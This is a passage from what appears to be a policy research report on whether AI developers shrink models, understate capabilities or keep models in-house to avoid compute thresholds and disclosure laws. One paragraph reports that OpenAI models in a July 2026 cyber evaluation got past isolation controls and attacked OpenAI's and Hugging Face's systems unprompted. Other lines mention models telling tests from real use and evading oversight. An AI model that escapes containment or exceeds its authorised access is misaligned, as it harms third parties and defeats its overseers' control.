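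The engineers also adapted the model itself. DeepSeek-V3 contains 256 specialised sub-networks, or "experts", and sends each token to eight of them, plus one that all tokens share. If those eight were all on different machines, the token would have to cross the relatively slow network between machines eight times. DeepSeek grouped the experts by machine and limited each token to four machines, so each token crosses the network at most four times. Faster links inside each machine then pass it on to the right chips.

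During training, up to 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip still handled data transfers instead of the model's own arithmetic, a loss of up to 15 percent of the chip's computing power. The export limits account for only part of this loss, because unrestricted chips also have to move data between machines.

There is a dispute over whether the limits spurred DeepSeek's efficiency or only held it back. Zhao and colleagues do attribute several design choices to the H800's weaknesses. But the largest savings they report would be worth having on any chip:

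- DeepSeek-V3, with few parameters active at once, needs about 250 billion training operations per token, against 2,448 billion for Llama 3.1 405B.
- It stores about 70 kilobytes of working memory for each token of a conversation, against 516 for the Llama model.
- It does much of its training arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which take half the memory of 16-bit ones. In tests on two smaller models, this reduced accuracy by less than 0.25 percent.

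A developer with plenty of H100s would have wanted these savings too, and the paper presents them mainly as ways to cut cost and memory use.

The evidence that the limits slowed DeepSeek is more direct. Its network design could connect up to 16,384 chips, but "policy and regulatory constraints" kept the company to just over 2,000. With all 16,384 running for the same time, DeepSeek could have used up to eight times as much training compute, or about 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP, well above the European threshold. It may not have had the money for that many chips. But its efficient methods would also have helped a larger model, so the limits could have encouraged some of the engineering while leaving DeepSeek with a weaker model than it would otherwise have built.

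### Renting chips abroad

Chinese companies could also use unmodified chips in other countries. One respondent commenting on the 2022 rule warned that these companies might rent computing power from foreign data centres. The Bureau of Industry and Security replied in October 2023 that it shared the concern, and asked for suggestions.

BIS issued a rule on remote access to advanced chips three years later. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that, since November 2026, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that gives a Chinese-headquartered company access to a combined total processing performance above 12 million. Linked data centres count together, so a customer can't stay below the limit just by spreading one job across several of them.

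The limit equals about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s would have had a total processing performance of about 32 million. 750 H100s running for three months at 40 percent of their top speed would provide about 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly a quarter of the European threshold for models. The rule limits the total available to a customer, so it comes closer to limiting training compute than the earlier controls on individual chips did.

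### What carries over to AI models

Nvidia had far more at stake than a developer facing California's law. Without the licence requirement, it would have sold about $7 billion of H20s in a single quarter. Under the notch model, a company accepts a large downgrade only when a rule is very expensive, and the H20 fits this pattern, with about 85 percent less arithmetic speed than the H100. The case is therefore a better guide to how developers would respond to a ban or a strict licensing law than to how they would respond to a duty to publish a safety framework. Nvidia could also sell its full-strength chips almost everywhere else and made the Chinese versions by modifying existing designs, whereas a developer that wants to stay below a training threshold has to train a different model.

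The speed of revision is more relevant to AI laws. The bureau took a year to respond, even though it could compare the specifications of the H800 and H100 and issue new rules without first publishing a proposal. California's threshold can change only through a new law, and legislators would often have to act without knowing how much compute developers had used.

The chip rules also have a different purpose, which is to limit what China's armed forces and AI developers can do, so a weaker chip partly achieves the aim even when the seller designed it to avoid the rule. If harm is measured by those capabilities, *m* was close to one for the H800, by the bureau's own assessment, and probably well below one for the H20. The H800 made the 2022 rule much less effective, but by the break-even formula it could not have made the harm greater than it would have been with no rule. A slower chip is also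 no less safe, since it can run the same model but takes longer. Nvidia's response is evidence of redesign and of repeated changes to the rules, but not of added harm.

The chip limits could still cause harm indirectly. Huang argued that keeping American chips out of China strengthens Chinese chip makers, although PC Gamer notes that the head of a chip company would be unlikely to support a ban on its exports. Beijing's preference for domestic processors makes his prediction more plausible, but also makes it hard to tell how much of any Chinese progress is due to American policy. DeepSeek has also released its communication and 8-bit arithmetic software for anyone to use. If the chip limits hastened that work, they helped developers everywhere train capable models with less compute, including any who wanted to stay below a legal threshold. DeepSeek's account doesn't establish that the work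 would have come later without the limits.

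## Training records: do AI models cluster below the legal lines?

Most evidence on models' training compute comes from outside estimates. The estimates available from mid-2025 show no cluster of models just below 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP, but they are too rough to rule one out.

### What avoidance would look like

If developers were avoiding a threshold, unusually many models would fall just under it and unusually few just over it, a pattern like the one in the studies of French firms. To link this pattern to the law, a researcher would want to see it only after lawmakers announced the threshold, and only among developers the law covers. Otherwise, the excess might only mean that many companies could afford about that much compute at the time.

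The timing is hard to check because few known models were above the thresholds when they were introduced. According to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), the first model in its database above 10^26 FLOP was Grok-3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released sixteen months after Biden's executive order introduced that figure. No known model had exceeded it before the order. The record is slightly longer for the European threshold. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, put the largest model of 2023, Google's Gemini Ultra, at 5 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above that threshold.

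A comparison group is also hard to find. Kumar and Manning point out that neither European nor American rules would apply to a model that a developer trains and offers only in another jurisdiction, such as China. But American export limits have restricted Chinese developers' compute, so DeepSeek's modest training runs can't show what an American company would have built without the AI Act.

### Models above each line

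In mid-2025, Epoch AI listed 33 models that it believed had used at least 10^25 FLOP. To find them, it searched recent releases from companies with enough hardware, the top models on the main benchmarks and leaderboards, and the most-downloaded large open-weight models. It gave compute figures for 25 of them, and those figures fall into the following ranges.

| Estimated training compute | Number of models |
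|---|---|
| 1.0 to 1.25 × 10^25 FLOP | 6 |
| 1.25 to 4 × 10^25 FLOP | 13 |
| 4 to 7 × 10^25 FLOP | 4 |
| 7 × 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP | 0 |
| Above 10^26 FLOP | 2 |
| No figure, but probably above 10^25 FLOP | 8 |

Six models are within 25 percent of the European threshold, although developers trying to avoid it should have left a gap just above it. One is Mistral Large, from the French company Mistral, at about 1.1 × 10^25. If that estimate is right, Mistral could have stayed below the threshold by using about a tenth less compute. Epoch estimates that its successor, Mistral Large 2, used roughly twice as much as Mistral Large. If developers were avoiding the American threshold of 10^26, models should cluster just below it, but no estimate falls between 6.4 × 10^25 and 1.5 × 10^26.

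These tests are weak, partly because they come too early. When Epoch compiled the list, the European duties were about to begin and California's law was not yet in force. A developer might have ignored the thresholds in 2024 but considered them carefully in 2026.

Epoch may also have misclassified some models. It calculated 8.4 × 10^24 for Inflection-2.5, one of the six, but raised the figure to 10^25 because the model outperformed an earlier one that had used that much compute. Epoch also identified 22 models that it thought were under 10^25 but could not confidently exclude. It grouped them because their compute was uncertain, so the group does not show that models cluster just below the threshold, and some may be far below it.

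### What the forecasts can reveal

A forecast based on past behaviour roughly indicates how many large models developers would build if the law made no difference. Epoch's May 2025 report projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 (about 10 in its cautious scenario and about 80 in its aggressive one) and more than 200 by the start of 2030.

Kumar and Manning's median forecast for the end of 2028 is 165 models above 10^25 (90 percent interval 103 to 306) and 81 above 10^26 (45 to 148). They project the total compute available for AI, set aside a share for training models that developers release, and divide that share among models of different sizes according to the pattern of 2017 to 2023.

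In that pattern, each group of models used 8 to 12.6 times as much total compute as the group of models a tenth the size. Because each model in the larger group also used about ten times as much compute, the two groups contained roughly equal numbers of models. Nearly all the data predate the thresholds, so this even spread could serve as the smooth curve that a bunching study needs.

Kumar and Manning warn that the rules could make releasing covered models less attractive to companies, in which case their forecast would be too high. A shortfall might then be a sign of avoidance, but only if it were very large. Developers could withhold or shrink 36 of the 81 models expected above 10^26, or 44 percent, and the total would still be within the forecast's interval. A fall in investment would produce the same shortfall even if the rules had no effect.

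In the forecast, the number of models above a fixed threshold grows every year, but a threshold set at a tenth of the largest training run to date would catch a median of 14 to 16 new models annually, keeping the regulator's workload steady. Developers would also find it harder to aim just below such a threshold, because a rival's larger run could raise it. However, a rising threshold also rewards developers for waiting.

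### Why nobody can yet run a proper bunching test

By the end of 2028 there should be enough models for a useful test. Kumar and Manning's medians imply about 84 models between 10^25 and 10^26. If these are evenly spread on a logarithmic scale, about eight will be between 7.9 × 10^25 and 10^26. In the notch model with *b* at $100 million, a compliance cost of $1 million leads every developer that wanted to use up to 1.26 times the threshold to stay just below it, which would add about eight more models to that range. If eight were expected, chance alone would produce sixteen or more less than 1 percent of the time. With exact compute figures, a researcher could probably detect even the mild avoidance that a light rule would cause.

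Without those figures, the cluster could not be detected. Where developers disclose too little, Epoch infers a language model's training compute from its benchmark scores. When Epoch tested this method on models whose compute was known, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. If estimates are as likely to be too high as too low, a model that used 9.5 × 10^25 FLOP would appear to be above 10^26 nearly half the time. The eight extra models would be scattered across a range that already contained nearly sixty, and no one would notice the addition.

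The method is also likely to misplace the models most relevant to this question. It estimates training compute from performance, so it can overestimate the compute used by an unusually efficient model. In Epoch's checks, it put Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B at 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP when the model had used 7.9 × 10^24, and a Llama 3 model at 2.0 × 10^25 when it had used 6.3 × 10^24. Both estimates were above the European threshold, although both models were below it. If a developer stayed below the threshold while keeping its model strong, the method would tend to make the same error.

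Gaps in the database add to the problem. Of the 70 notable base models from 2023, only 44 have a known compute figure. Coverage is also thinner for models far below the frontier. Epoch knew of at least 324 models above 10^23 but counted only 156 of them as notable. As leading models grow, more of those just below 10^25 will be too ordinary to include, so an excess there would be easy to miss.

The European Commission should have better information, because developers must notify it when a model will cross the 10^25 threshold. Notifications alone could show a shortage of models just above the threshold but not a cluster just below it, because a developer that stops at 9 × 10^24 doesn't have to notify the Commission.

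Leading developers have recently published more about their training, but not the number that the laws use. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released a measure of how well the company's models predict text after pretraining, the main training run. He acknowledged in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that this would help competitors, but considered shared safety measures more urgent. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, responded with his company's curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) and said that laboratories rarely share such data.

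The measure, called pretraining loss, falls as predictions improve. Better data and methods can reduce it without extra compute, so an outsider can't use it to calculate how close a model came to 10^26. Its supporters see this as an advantage. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi quotes a researcher at the testing organisation METR, writing in a personal capacity, who favours the measure over compute alone because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from efficiency.

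### Smaller training runs for commercial reasons

Even exact figures would not establish motive, because developers have often cut or held back training compute for reasons unrelated to the law. The best-known case is GPT-5, which OpenAI released in the summer of 2025. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports Epoch's finding that GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5, released that February. Earlier GPT generations had each used roughly a hundred times as much as the one before. On that trend, GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP.

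One obstacle was a shortage of chips. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch, estimated that OpenAI had about 500,000 chips at the start of 2025 and that a run of 10^27 FLOP would need at least 200,000, and probably more. OpenAI would have had to commit around half its chips to the run for three months, when it also needed them to serve customers and run experiments. Josh You told Transformer that this "would be pretty irresponsible".

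The other obstacle was that the extra compute improved performance too little. GPT-4.5 was large and widely seen as a disappointment, and You believes that OpenAI thought it was worse at coding than one of Anthropic's smaller models. Researchers had also found ways to improve performance with less compute, such as the reasoning training behind o1. Epoch's researchers expected OpenAI to resume larger pretraining runs with GPT-6, once it had enough chips.

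The thresholds are a much less convincing explanation. Epoch lists GPT-4.5 at about 6.4 × 10^25, so OpenAI would have had to cut training compute by 84 percent from that level to get below the European line. No American law with a 10^26 threshold was in force when GPT-5 came out. OpenAI could have anticipated one, but the chip shortage and the disappointing results would have been reason enough to train a smaller model anyway.

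Developers had also begun to favour smaller models before GPT-5. Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it*, published in December 2024, describes how mid-sized models from Google and Anthropic matched or beat the companies' older, larger ones that year. Large models cost more to train and run, so a company has little reason to sell one if it can get most of the same ability into a smaller model. Anthropic charged $75 per million output tokens for Claude 3 Opus and $15 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which it said was better on a number of benchmarks.

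Outsiders disagree about how often developers do this. Understanding AI reports a claim by the research firm SemiAnalysis that Anthropic finished training Claude 3.5 Opus and used it to improve 3.5 Sonnet instead of releasing it. But Epoch quotes Amodei as saying no larger or more expensive model was involved in training 3.5 Sonnet. If the company and its close observers can't settle how one model was made, researchers will struggle to infer motives from compute totals.

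OpenAI's newly published data broadly support the commercial account. Zvi points out that pretraining loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, and concludes that OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from reasoning and other training after the main run. Ord, who proposed a separate threshold for models that reason at length, worries that the curve's shape is an artefact of how OpenAI measured it. Zvi doubts this but accepts it is possible.

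Pretraining then began to improve again with GPT-5.3 in early 2026, soon after California's law took effect. That timing would be less likely if OpenAI had been holding back its training runs to avoid the law. But it is only suggestive, because greater efficiency can lower pretraining loss without a larger training run.

### Frontier models trained with less than 10^26

In December 2026, Anthropic provided the clearest evidence so far that a model can be below the American threshold and still be among the strongest. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, said that most of the Claude models the company had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier of AI capability, used less than 10^26 FLOP. The Chinese financial newswire 财联社 attributes the same statement to Anthropic in *Anthropic：已就前沿模型发展节奏问题与OpenAI进行了交流* (2026).

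McCandlish gave no figures for individual models, so nobody outside the company can tell how close they came to the legal threshold. If several had used 9.8 × 10^25 operations, it would look very much as if the company was avoiding the threshold, but if they had used 4 × 10^25, the threshold would be an unlikely reason for their size.

Anthropic could have afforded many training runs above the threshold of 10^26 operations, so a shortage of money is not the reason. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, a note for Epoch, that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. If an H100 costs $2 an hour and runs at 40 percent of its top speed, 10^26 operations would cost about $140 million, or 1.4 percent of that quarter's spending. Anthropic evidently had other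 uses for the compute, such as serving customers, running experiments and training models further after the main run.

Staying below 10^26 would also have brought little legal advantage. A company of Anthropic's size takes on California's heavier duties as soon as it trains one model above that threshold. Keeping its other models below the threshold would mainly avoid the duties that apply to each frontier model, such as the report that National Law Review says a developer must publish before release.

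Anthropic also favours a federal threshold of 10^25, which would probably cover many of these models. A company that had shrunk its models to escape a threshold of 10^26 would have little reason to ask for one ten times lower. Sacks's charge of regulatory capture would explain why Anthropic wants the lower threshold, but not why it would have shrunk its models to avoid the higher one.

Anthropic had mentioned the same figure before. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) quotes a note from March 2025 by someone who had heard from Anthropic that Claude 3.7 Sonnet would not count as a 10^26 FLOP model. The company also said that the model had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train and that it expected future models to be much bigger. So Anthropic knew the model was below 10^26, but it did not claim to have chosen the size to stay below that figure.

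McCandlish's statement weakens one argument for compute thresholds more than it supports the claim about avoidance. If some Claude models advanced the frontier with less than a tenth of the compute that Sacks attributes to leading models, better methods can make up for a large difference in compute, at least for some tasks. The models trained with the most compute may therefore not be the most capable, although defenders of the thresholds expect them to be.

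California's law can therefore fail to cover a very strong model even if the developer never tried to avoid the law. This is the coverage gap Newsom described, not a substitution effect, because the model's users haven't switched from a covered model.

A lower threshold would close part of the gap, but it would also cover more companies. A threshold of 10^25 would cover about twice as many models as one of 10^26 at the end of 2028, going by Kumar and Manning's median projections.

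### Dangerous incidents that the line may not cover

The question of coverage became more urgent in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke out of a test and attacked another company. *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that OpenAI was running internal cybersecurity evaluations with reduced safeguards. The models got around the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI had not instructed them to target Hugging Face.

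California's law requires a report of such an event only if the model is above the threshold and the event meets the definition of a critical safety incident. National Law Review lists the main cases as unauthorised access to a model's weights, a loss of control that causes death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model deceiving its developer to subvert safety controls. An attack that damages another company's computers but injures nobody might qualify only under the last case, if at all.

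CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that advocates of stricter regulation wanted the law to cover more incidents like the recent hackings. In September, Newsom asked state agencies to recommend how to include "a range of loss-of-control incidents". The agencies' report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, appeared on November 16, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*.

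The recommendations would make the law considerably more demanding, but they aren't binding until the legislature acts. CalMatters lists wider incident reporting, a deadline of 48 hours instead of 15 days for reporting critical incidents, tests by independent auditors, and a power for officials to order an emergency shutdown.

The sources are less clear about which models the new duties would cover. McCandlish says the report also addresses incidents outside the compute threshold, but CalMatters' account of the recommendations does not mention the threshold. Random Lengths News describes baseline standards for "all AI companies", while UA.News says they would apply to major developers of advanced models.

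If legislators expanded the list of reportable incidents but kept the threshold at 10^26 FLOP, a developer would have 48 hours to report an escape by a model trained with 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP, but might not have to report the same escape by a model trained with 9 × 10^25. Audits and the risk of a shutdown would also make crossing the threshold much more expensive. Developers have had little reason so far to stay below California's threshold, but these changes could give them one.

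## Case reports: capabilities understated, undisclosed or kept in-house

A developer doesn't have to build a smaller model to escape a rule. It can build the model it wanted and keep regulators from learning what the model can do, and training records would not reveal this. Developers could do so in four ways:

- describing a product as less capable than it is
- not testing for a capability that would trigger duties
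- testing but not publishing the results
- using a model only inside the company, when the main duties begin at release.

Companies also keep secrets for ordinary commercial reasons, so a case supports the critics only if the developer would have been more open, or more careful, without the rule.

### Tesla's driver-assistance classification

California requires permits and yearly reports from companies that test autonomous vehicles on its roads. Tesla has avoided most of these requirements by telling the state's Department of Motor Vehicles that its "Full Self-Driving" software does not make a car autonomous. Tesla classes the software as Level 2 on the Society of Automotive Engineers' scale, which means it does part of the driving but a person must stay behind the wheel and pay attention.

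Axios' *Tesla says "Full Self-Driving" software doesn't actually make cars autonomous* (2021) quotes Tesla's letters to the department. In November 2020, Tesla wrote that its test software was "not capable of recognizing or responding" to various things, including emergency vehicles, construction zones and unmapped roads. A month later, it added that even the finished version would remain at Level 2. Autoblog (2021) notes that this put the software in the same class as Cadillac's Super Cruise.

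Tesla's customers heard a more optimistic account. According to Fortune (2021), the company charged $10,000 for its Full Self-Driving package, and its chief executive, Elon Musk, expected that before the end of 2021 Tesla's cars would drive themselves more safely than people could. Engadget's *Tesla told the California DMV Elon Musk exaggerated Full Self-Driving timeline* reports that Tesla employees privately told the DMV that Musk had overstated the timeline.

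California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025) announces the department's decision that Tesla's terms "autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" were misleading. Tesla had advertised a system designed for trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat", although its cars could not operate autonomously then or at the time of the ruling. A judge proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licences for 30 days. The DMV permanently stayed the manufacturing suspension and gave Tesla 60 days to deal with the word "autopilot" before the dealer suspension took effect.

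Tesla had already changed the other name to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". It still uses that name in the United States but switched to "Tesla Assisted Driving" in Europe after German objections, according to *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback* (Lambert, 2026).

The ruling implies that Tesla's modest description to the regulator was closer to the truth than its advertising. Unlike Volkswagen, which deceived regulators about its cars, Tesla seems to have described its software accurately and benefited from the Level 2 classification. That classification depends on whether a person must supervise the software, not on how well it drives, so Tesla could keep improving the software without a permit as long as it kept a driver in charge.

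As a result, the state got less information. According to Electrek, Tesla reported few autonomous miles to the DMV and claimed to test on private roads or in states with lighter disclosure rules. CarBuzz adds that the company reported no autonomous tests on California's highways in 2020. Selected owners were trying the software in their own cars at the time.

Regulation probably explains the classification, at least in part, but it didn't necessarily make the roads more dangerous. Without the rule, Tesla would presumably have given the same software to the same drivers, so *m* is about one. The product's name may have made some drivers less attentive, but Tesla chose the name to sell cars, and the permit rules, if anything, gave the company a reason to describe the software modestly.

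The classification stopped being useful to Tesla once it wanted driverless cars. Teslarati's *Tesla crosses major Unsupervised Self-Driving milestone* (2026) reports that the company's robotaxis had driven a million unsupervised miles by September 2026. Tesla had removed safety monitors from most of its fleet in Texas and Florida, but kept them in the San Francisco Bay Area because of California's permit rules.

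In Nevada, Tesla accepted a permit for ten fully autonomous cars after asking for as many as 5,000. It must report any accident or system failure there within five business days (Teslarati, *Tesla finally got its Nevada Robotaxi Permit but with a few catches*, 2026). Lambert (2026), in *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones*, gives the second quarter of 2027 as the latest target for unsupervised driving in customers' own cars. Like the American banks that grew past $10 billion, Tesla accepted heavier duties when its business required it.

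### Tests not run and results not published

Outsiders usually can't tell whether a developer never ran a test or ran it and kept the result private. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the broadest survey of what developers publish, scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about their main models.

Twelve of the companies published tests of what their models could do. Only four (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) tested for risks before release and published the results at release. The other nine, including Google, Meta and xAI, did not. Nine of the 13 companies published a list of the risks they had considered, so at least five listed risks but reported no test results at release. Some of those companies may have run tests without reporting them.

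Wan and colleagues suggest that the difference has a commercial reason, because a good capability score helps sell a model, whereas a bad risk result could help a customer sue. They also attribute secrecy about training data to copyright lawsuits, and secrecy about compute to competition. These pressures don't fully determine what a company does, since IBM scored 95 out of 100 while xAI and Midjourney scored 14.

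Compute thresholds are a weaker explanation. The Index covers the companies' main models as of May 2025, before the European duties began and seven months before California's law took effect. AI21 Labs stopped publishing its training compute, although its last figure, 6 × 10^23 FLOP, was about a seventeenth of the European threshold for systemic risk. Companies that signed the European code of practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act, scored slightly higher than the others, but more open companies may have been more willing to sign.

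The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, but the two figures are hard to compare, so the drop may not be a reaction to new laws. Of the 100 questions, 55 were new and only nine were unchanged, and Wan and colleagues deliberately made several questions stricter. They also added companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and xAI, and only seven companies wrote their own reports, down from 14 the year before.

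Some of the decline was genuine, as with AI21 Labs, but the averages don't show how much. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's website, presents these scores as current. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that frontier model developers still rarely report results on responsible AI benchmarks.

California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) now requires some of this information, but a company's duties depend on its size. A startup that trains a model using more than 10^26 operations must publish its contact details, the release date, the model's languages and output types, and its intended uses and restrictions, but does not have to report any risk tests. A company with more than $500 million in revenue must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators.

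The law leaves the choice of tests to the developer. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, developers must explain "whether and how" they assess catastrophic risk. The statute only requires a large developer to describe its approach to using independent assessments, although Brookings says the assessments themselves are a required part of the safety framework.

Developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. A company therefore breaks the law if it finds a dangerous capability and denies it, but probably not if it runs a weak test and honestly reports finding nothing. This means developers still have an incentive to test less. The Index contains no example of a developer skipping a test for this reason, but such a decision would rarely become public.

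A developer that does test can still redact its reports, because the law allows this to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer must describe what it removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full version for five years. The state could then inspect that version if a dispute arose.

The clearest case of a government reducing what the public learns is American. De Mooy writes that, days after President Trump signed the order on voluntary government testing in June 2026, his administration reportedly told the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation to stop publishing its model assessments. This is a case of government secrecy rather than of developers trying to avoid a threshold.

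### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public allegation that a company had broken California's AI safety law came five weeks after the law took effect. OpenAI released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, on February 5, 2026, and rated it "High" for cybersecurity risk. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a watchdog then accused OpenAI of violating the law, which OpenAI disputes.

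OpenAI's safety framework calls for extra safeguards when a model's cyber risk is high, to prevent the model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released such a model without these safeguards. California law requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, so the omission would be illegal.

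OpenAI replied that it had complied. It interpreted the framework as requiring those safeguards only if a model with high cyber risk can also operate independently over long periods, and said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown that ability. OpenAI acknowledged that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had no definitive way to measure such autonomy. It had relied on substitute tests and the judgment of its internal experts.

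The Midas Project answered that OpenAI couldn't rule out the ability, because an earlier, less advanced model had led public benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the framework didn't look ambiguous to him. The California attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

OpenAI thus declared one dangerous capability and denied another, autonomy, which by the company's own reading would have required more safeguards. This doesn't prove that OpenAI understated the model's capabilities. When nobody can measure a capability well, a company can sincerely prefer the interpretation that lets it release sooner. Competition gives OpenAI a plausible motive, since Nolan describes the model as part of an effort to regain the lead in AI coding.

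The law is a poor explanation for the missing safeguards. Without the law, OpenAI could have released the same model in the same way, and the Midas Project could only have accused it of breaking a promise. OpenAI also did not claim in its reply, as Nolan reports it, that the model fell below the compute threshold.

The law could do more damage by encouraging companies to make weaker promises in future frameworks. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, said that it basically asks a company to adopt "a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it. He would have had no grounds for complaint against a company that had promised less. If developers respond by making their promises vaguer, the rule's benefit, *r*, will shrink. They would have to do so openly, because the law requires a large developer to publish and justify any material change to its framework within 30 days.

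### Models used only inside the company

A rule that applies at release may leave a developer free to use a more powerful model in-house. California requires a transparency report when a developer "deploys" a model, which the Legislature defines as making it available to a third party. Sharing a model with outsiders mainly so they can help develop or evaluate it doesn't count as deployment.

The rest of the law still covers in-house use. A large developer's framework must address the decision to use a model extensively inside the company, the security of unreleased models, and the risk that a model will get around its overseers. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, the developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The state could therefore learn of a new risk almost three months after the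 developer assessed it, unless a critical incident required an earlier report. Startups above the compute threshold don't have to send these summaries.

The European rules are less clear. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models mostly begin when a company places a model on the market, and the Act's definition leaves out models used only for research, development or prototyping before then. Recital 97, in the Act's preamble, also excludes a company's own model if it is used only for internal processes, is not essential to a product or service for others, and does not affect people's rights. Under the same recital, however, models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties, and Article 55 requires their providers to assess risks from development as well as from release and use.

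A recital guides interpretation but is not binding by itself. If a laboratory spent six months using an unreleased model to write the laboratory's own software, the laboratory could argue that this use was still development, and a regulator could reply that the model was already doing ordinary work.

The public knows little about how developers used unreleased models in 2026, partly because California keeps the summaries confidential and exempts them from its public-records law. The best-documented case is the July test in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems. Duties that begin only at release would come too late to prevent such an event.

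Developers had reasons to keep models in-house before any of these laws applied. They need time to test a model, and they may prefer not to sell one that costs too much to run. One example from 2024 is the disputed claim that Anthropic used an unreleased Claude 3.5 Opus to improve a smaller model. Avoiding California's transparency report would be a weak motive, because the report is only a few pages long and withholding a major product would mean giving up the income from it.

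Government review has delayed at least one release. De Mooy reports that OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to selected users for two weeks in summer 2026, while the federal review process was taking shape. By August, about 100 organisations had approved access under that process, and the government had not published its criteria for choosing them. An approval requirement like the one in Senator Schiff's bill could make such delays longer and more common.

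The delay's effect on risk depends on the type of danger. Fewer outsiders can misuse a model that only its developer and a few approved customers can reach, so *m* is probably below one for misuse. It could be above one for loss of control if the developer gives the model broad access to internal systems and takes fewer precautions than it would for a public product. Nobody outside the companies has published enough about internal use to estimate that figure.

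### Developers that rated their own models as dangerous

Several leading developers have taken precautions against dangerous capabilities they had not confirmed, rather than understating what their models could do. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stricter set of protections in its own safety policy, although it had not established that the model needed them. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write that multiple companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

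OpenAI's "High" rating for GPT-5.3-Codex was also a precaution. The company said it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could fully automate cyberattacks, according to Fortune (2026), but it added automated monitoring and restricted access to the most advanced capabilities. In September 2026, OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra its first "Critical" rating for cybersecurity and limited the model's full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers.

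These decisions are evidence against the idea that developers routinely hide what their models can do. OpenAI gave up some sales by restricting access, and no law set the rating. It rated Astra "Critical" seven months after its candour about GPT-5.3-Codex had led to a legal complaint from the Midas Project. The group would have had no breach to allege if OpenAI had rated that model lower.

Companies may also have a competitive motive for giving their models high risk ratings. Customers can read a "High" rating for cyber risk as a sign that a model is very good with code, and the warning gives the company some protection from blame if criminals later misuse the model. Companies set the thresholds and choose the tests themselves, and the public learns only about the capabilities they decide to declare.

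The declarations also come from a small group of companies. Only seven of the 13 companies in the Transparency Index published any risk thresholds, and Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral, Midjourney and xAI did not. Outsiders can't tell whether a company that hasn't published its thresholds has a model above them. An honest developer can also miss dangerous capabilities. Models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, and Bengio and colleagues warn that this could leave such capabilities undetected before release.

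Declaring a dangerous capability has had few legal consequences so far, because a developer in California can avoid a penalty by following its own framework. But suppose a declaration led to a month's delay and cost a developer with $10 billion in yearly revenue $100 million, as in the earlier licensing example. If the penalty for concealment were $1 million, California's maximum per violation, the developer would save money by concealing the capability even if it were certain to be caught. If the penalty were 3 percent of revenue, as in Europe, or $300 million, declaring the capability would be cheaper once the chance of being caught exceeded one in three.

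The fine would deter less if the interruption were longer. Nineteen days without sales, the length of Anthropic's shutdown in the summer of 2026, would cost the same developer about $520 million, more than the whole fine. The calculation leaves out lost trust and lawsuits, which might matter more to a large company than the fine. But it suggests that the voluntary declarations of 2025 and 2026 are a poor guide to how developers would behave if a "Critical" rating could keep a product off the market.

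California's law makes concealment riskier by protecting employees who report serious dangers and requiring large developers to give them an anonymous way to do so internally. An employee can more easily expose a hidden test result than a capability nobody has tested for. So if declaring a capability became expensive, a developer that wanted to avoid the cost would do better to skip the test than to hide the result.

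## Natural experiments and surveys: what organisations that use AI do

Most organisations that use AI never train a model, so they respond to regulation mainly by choosing which models to use. If a rule makes a model expensive, late or unavailable, a hospital or software company can switch to another model, find a way around the restriction, or do the work without AI. Only switching models is a substitution effect. An organisation that stops using AI avoids AI errors but loses the benefits of AI, and its staff may make more mistakes.

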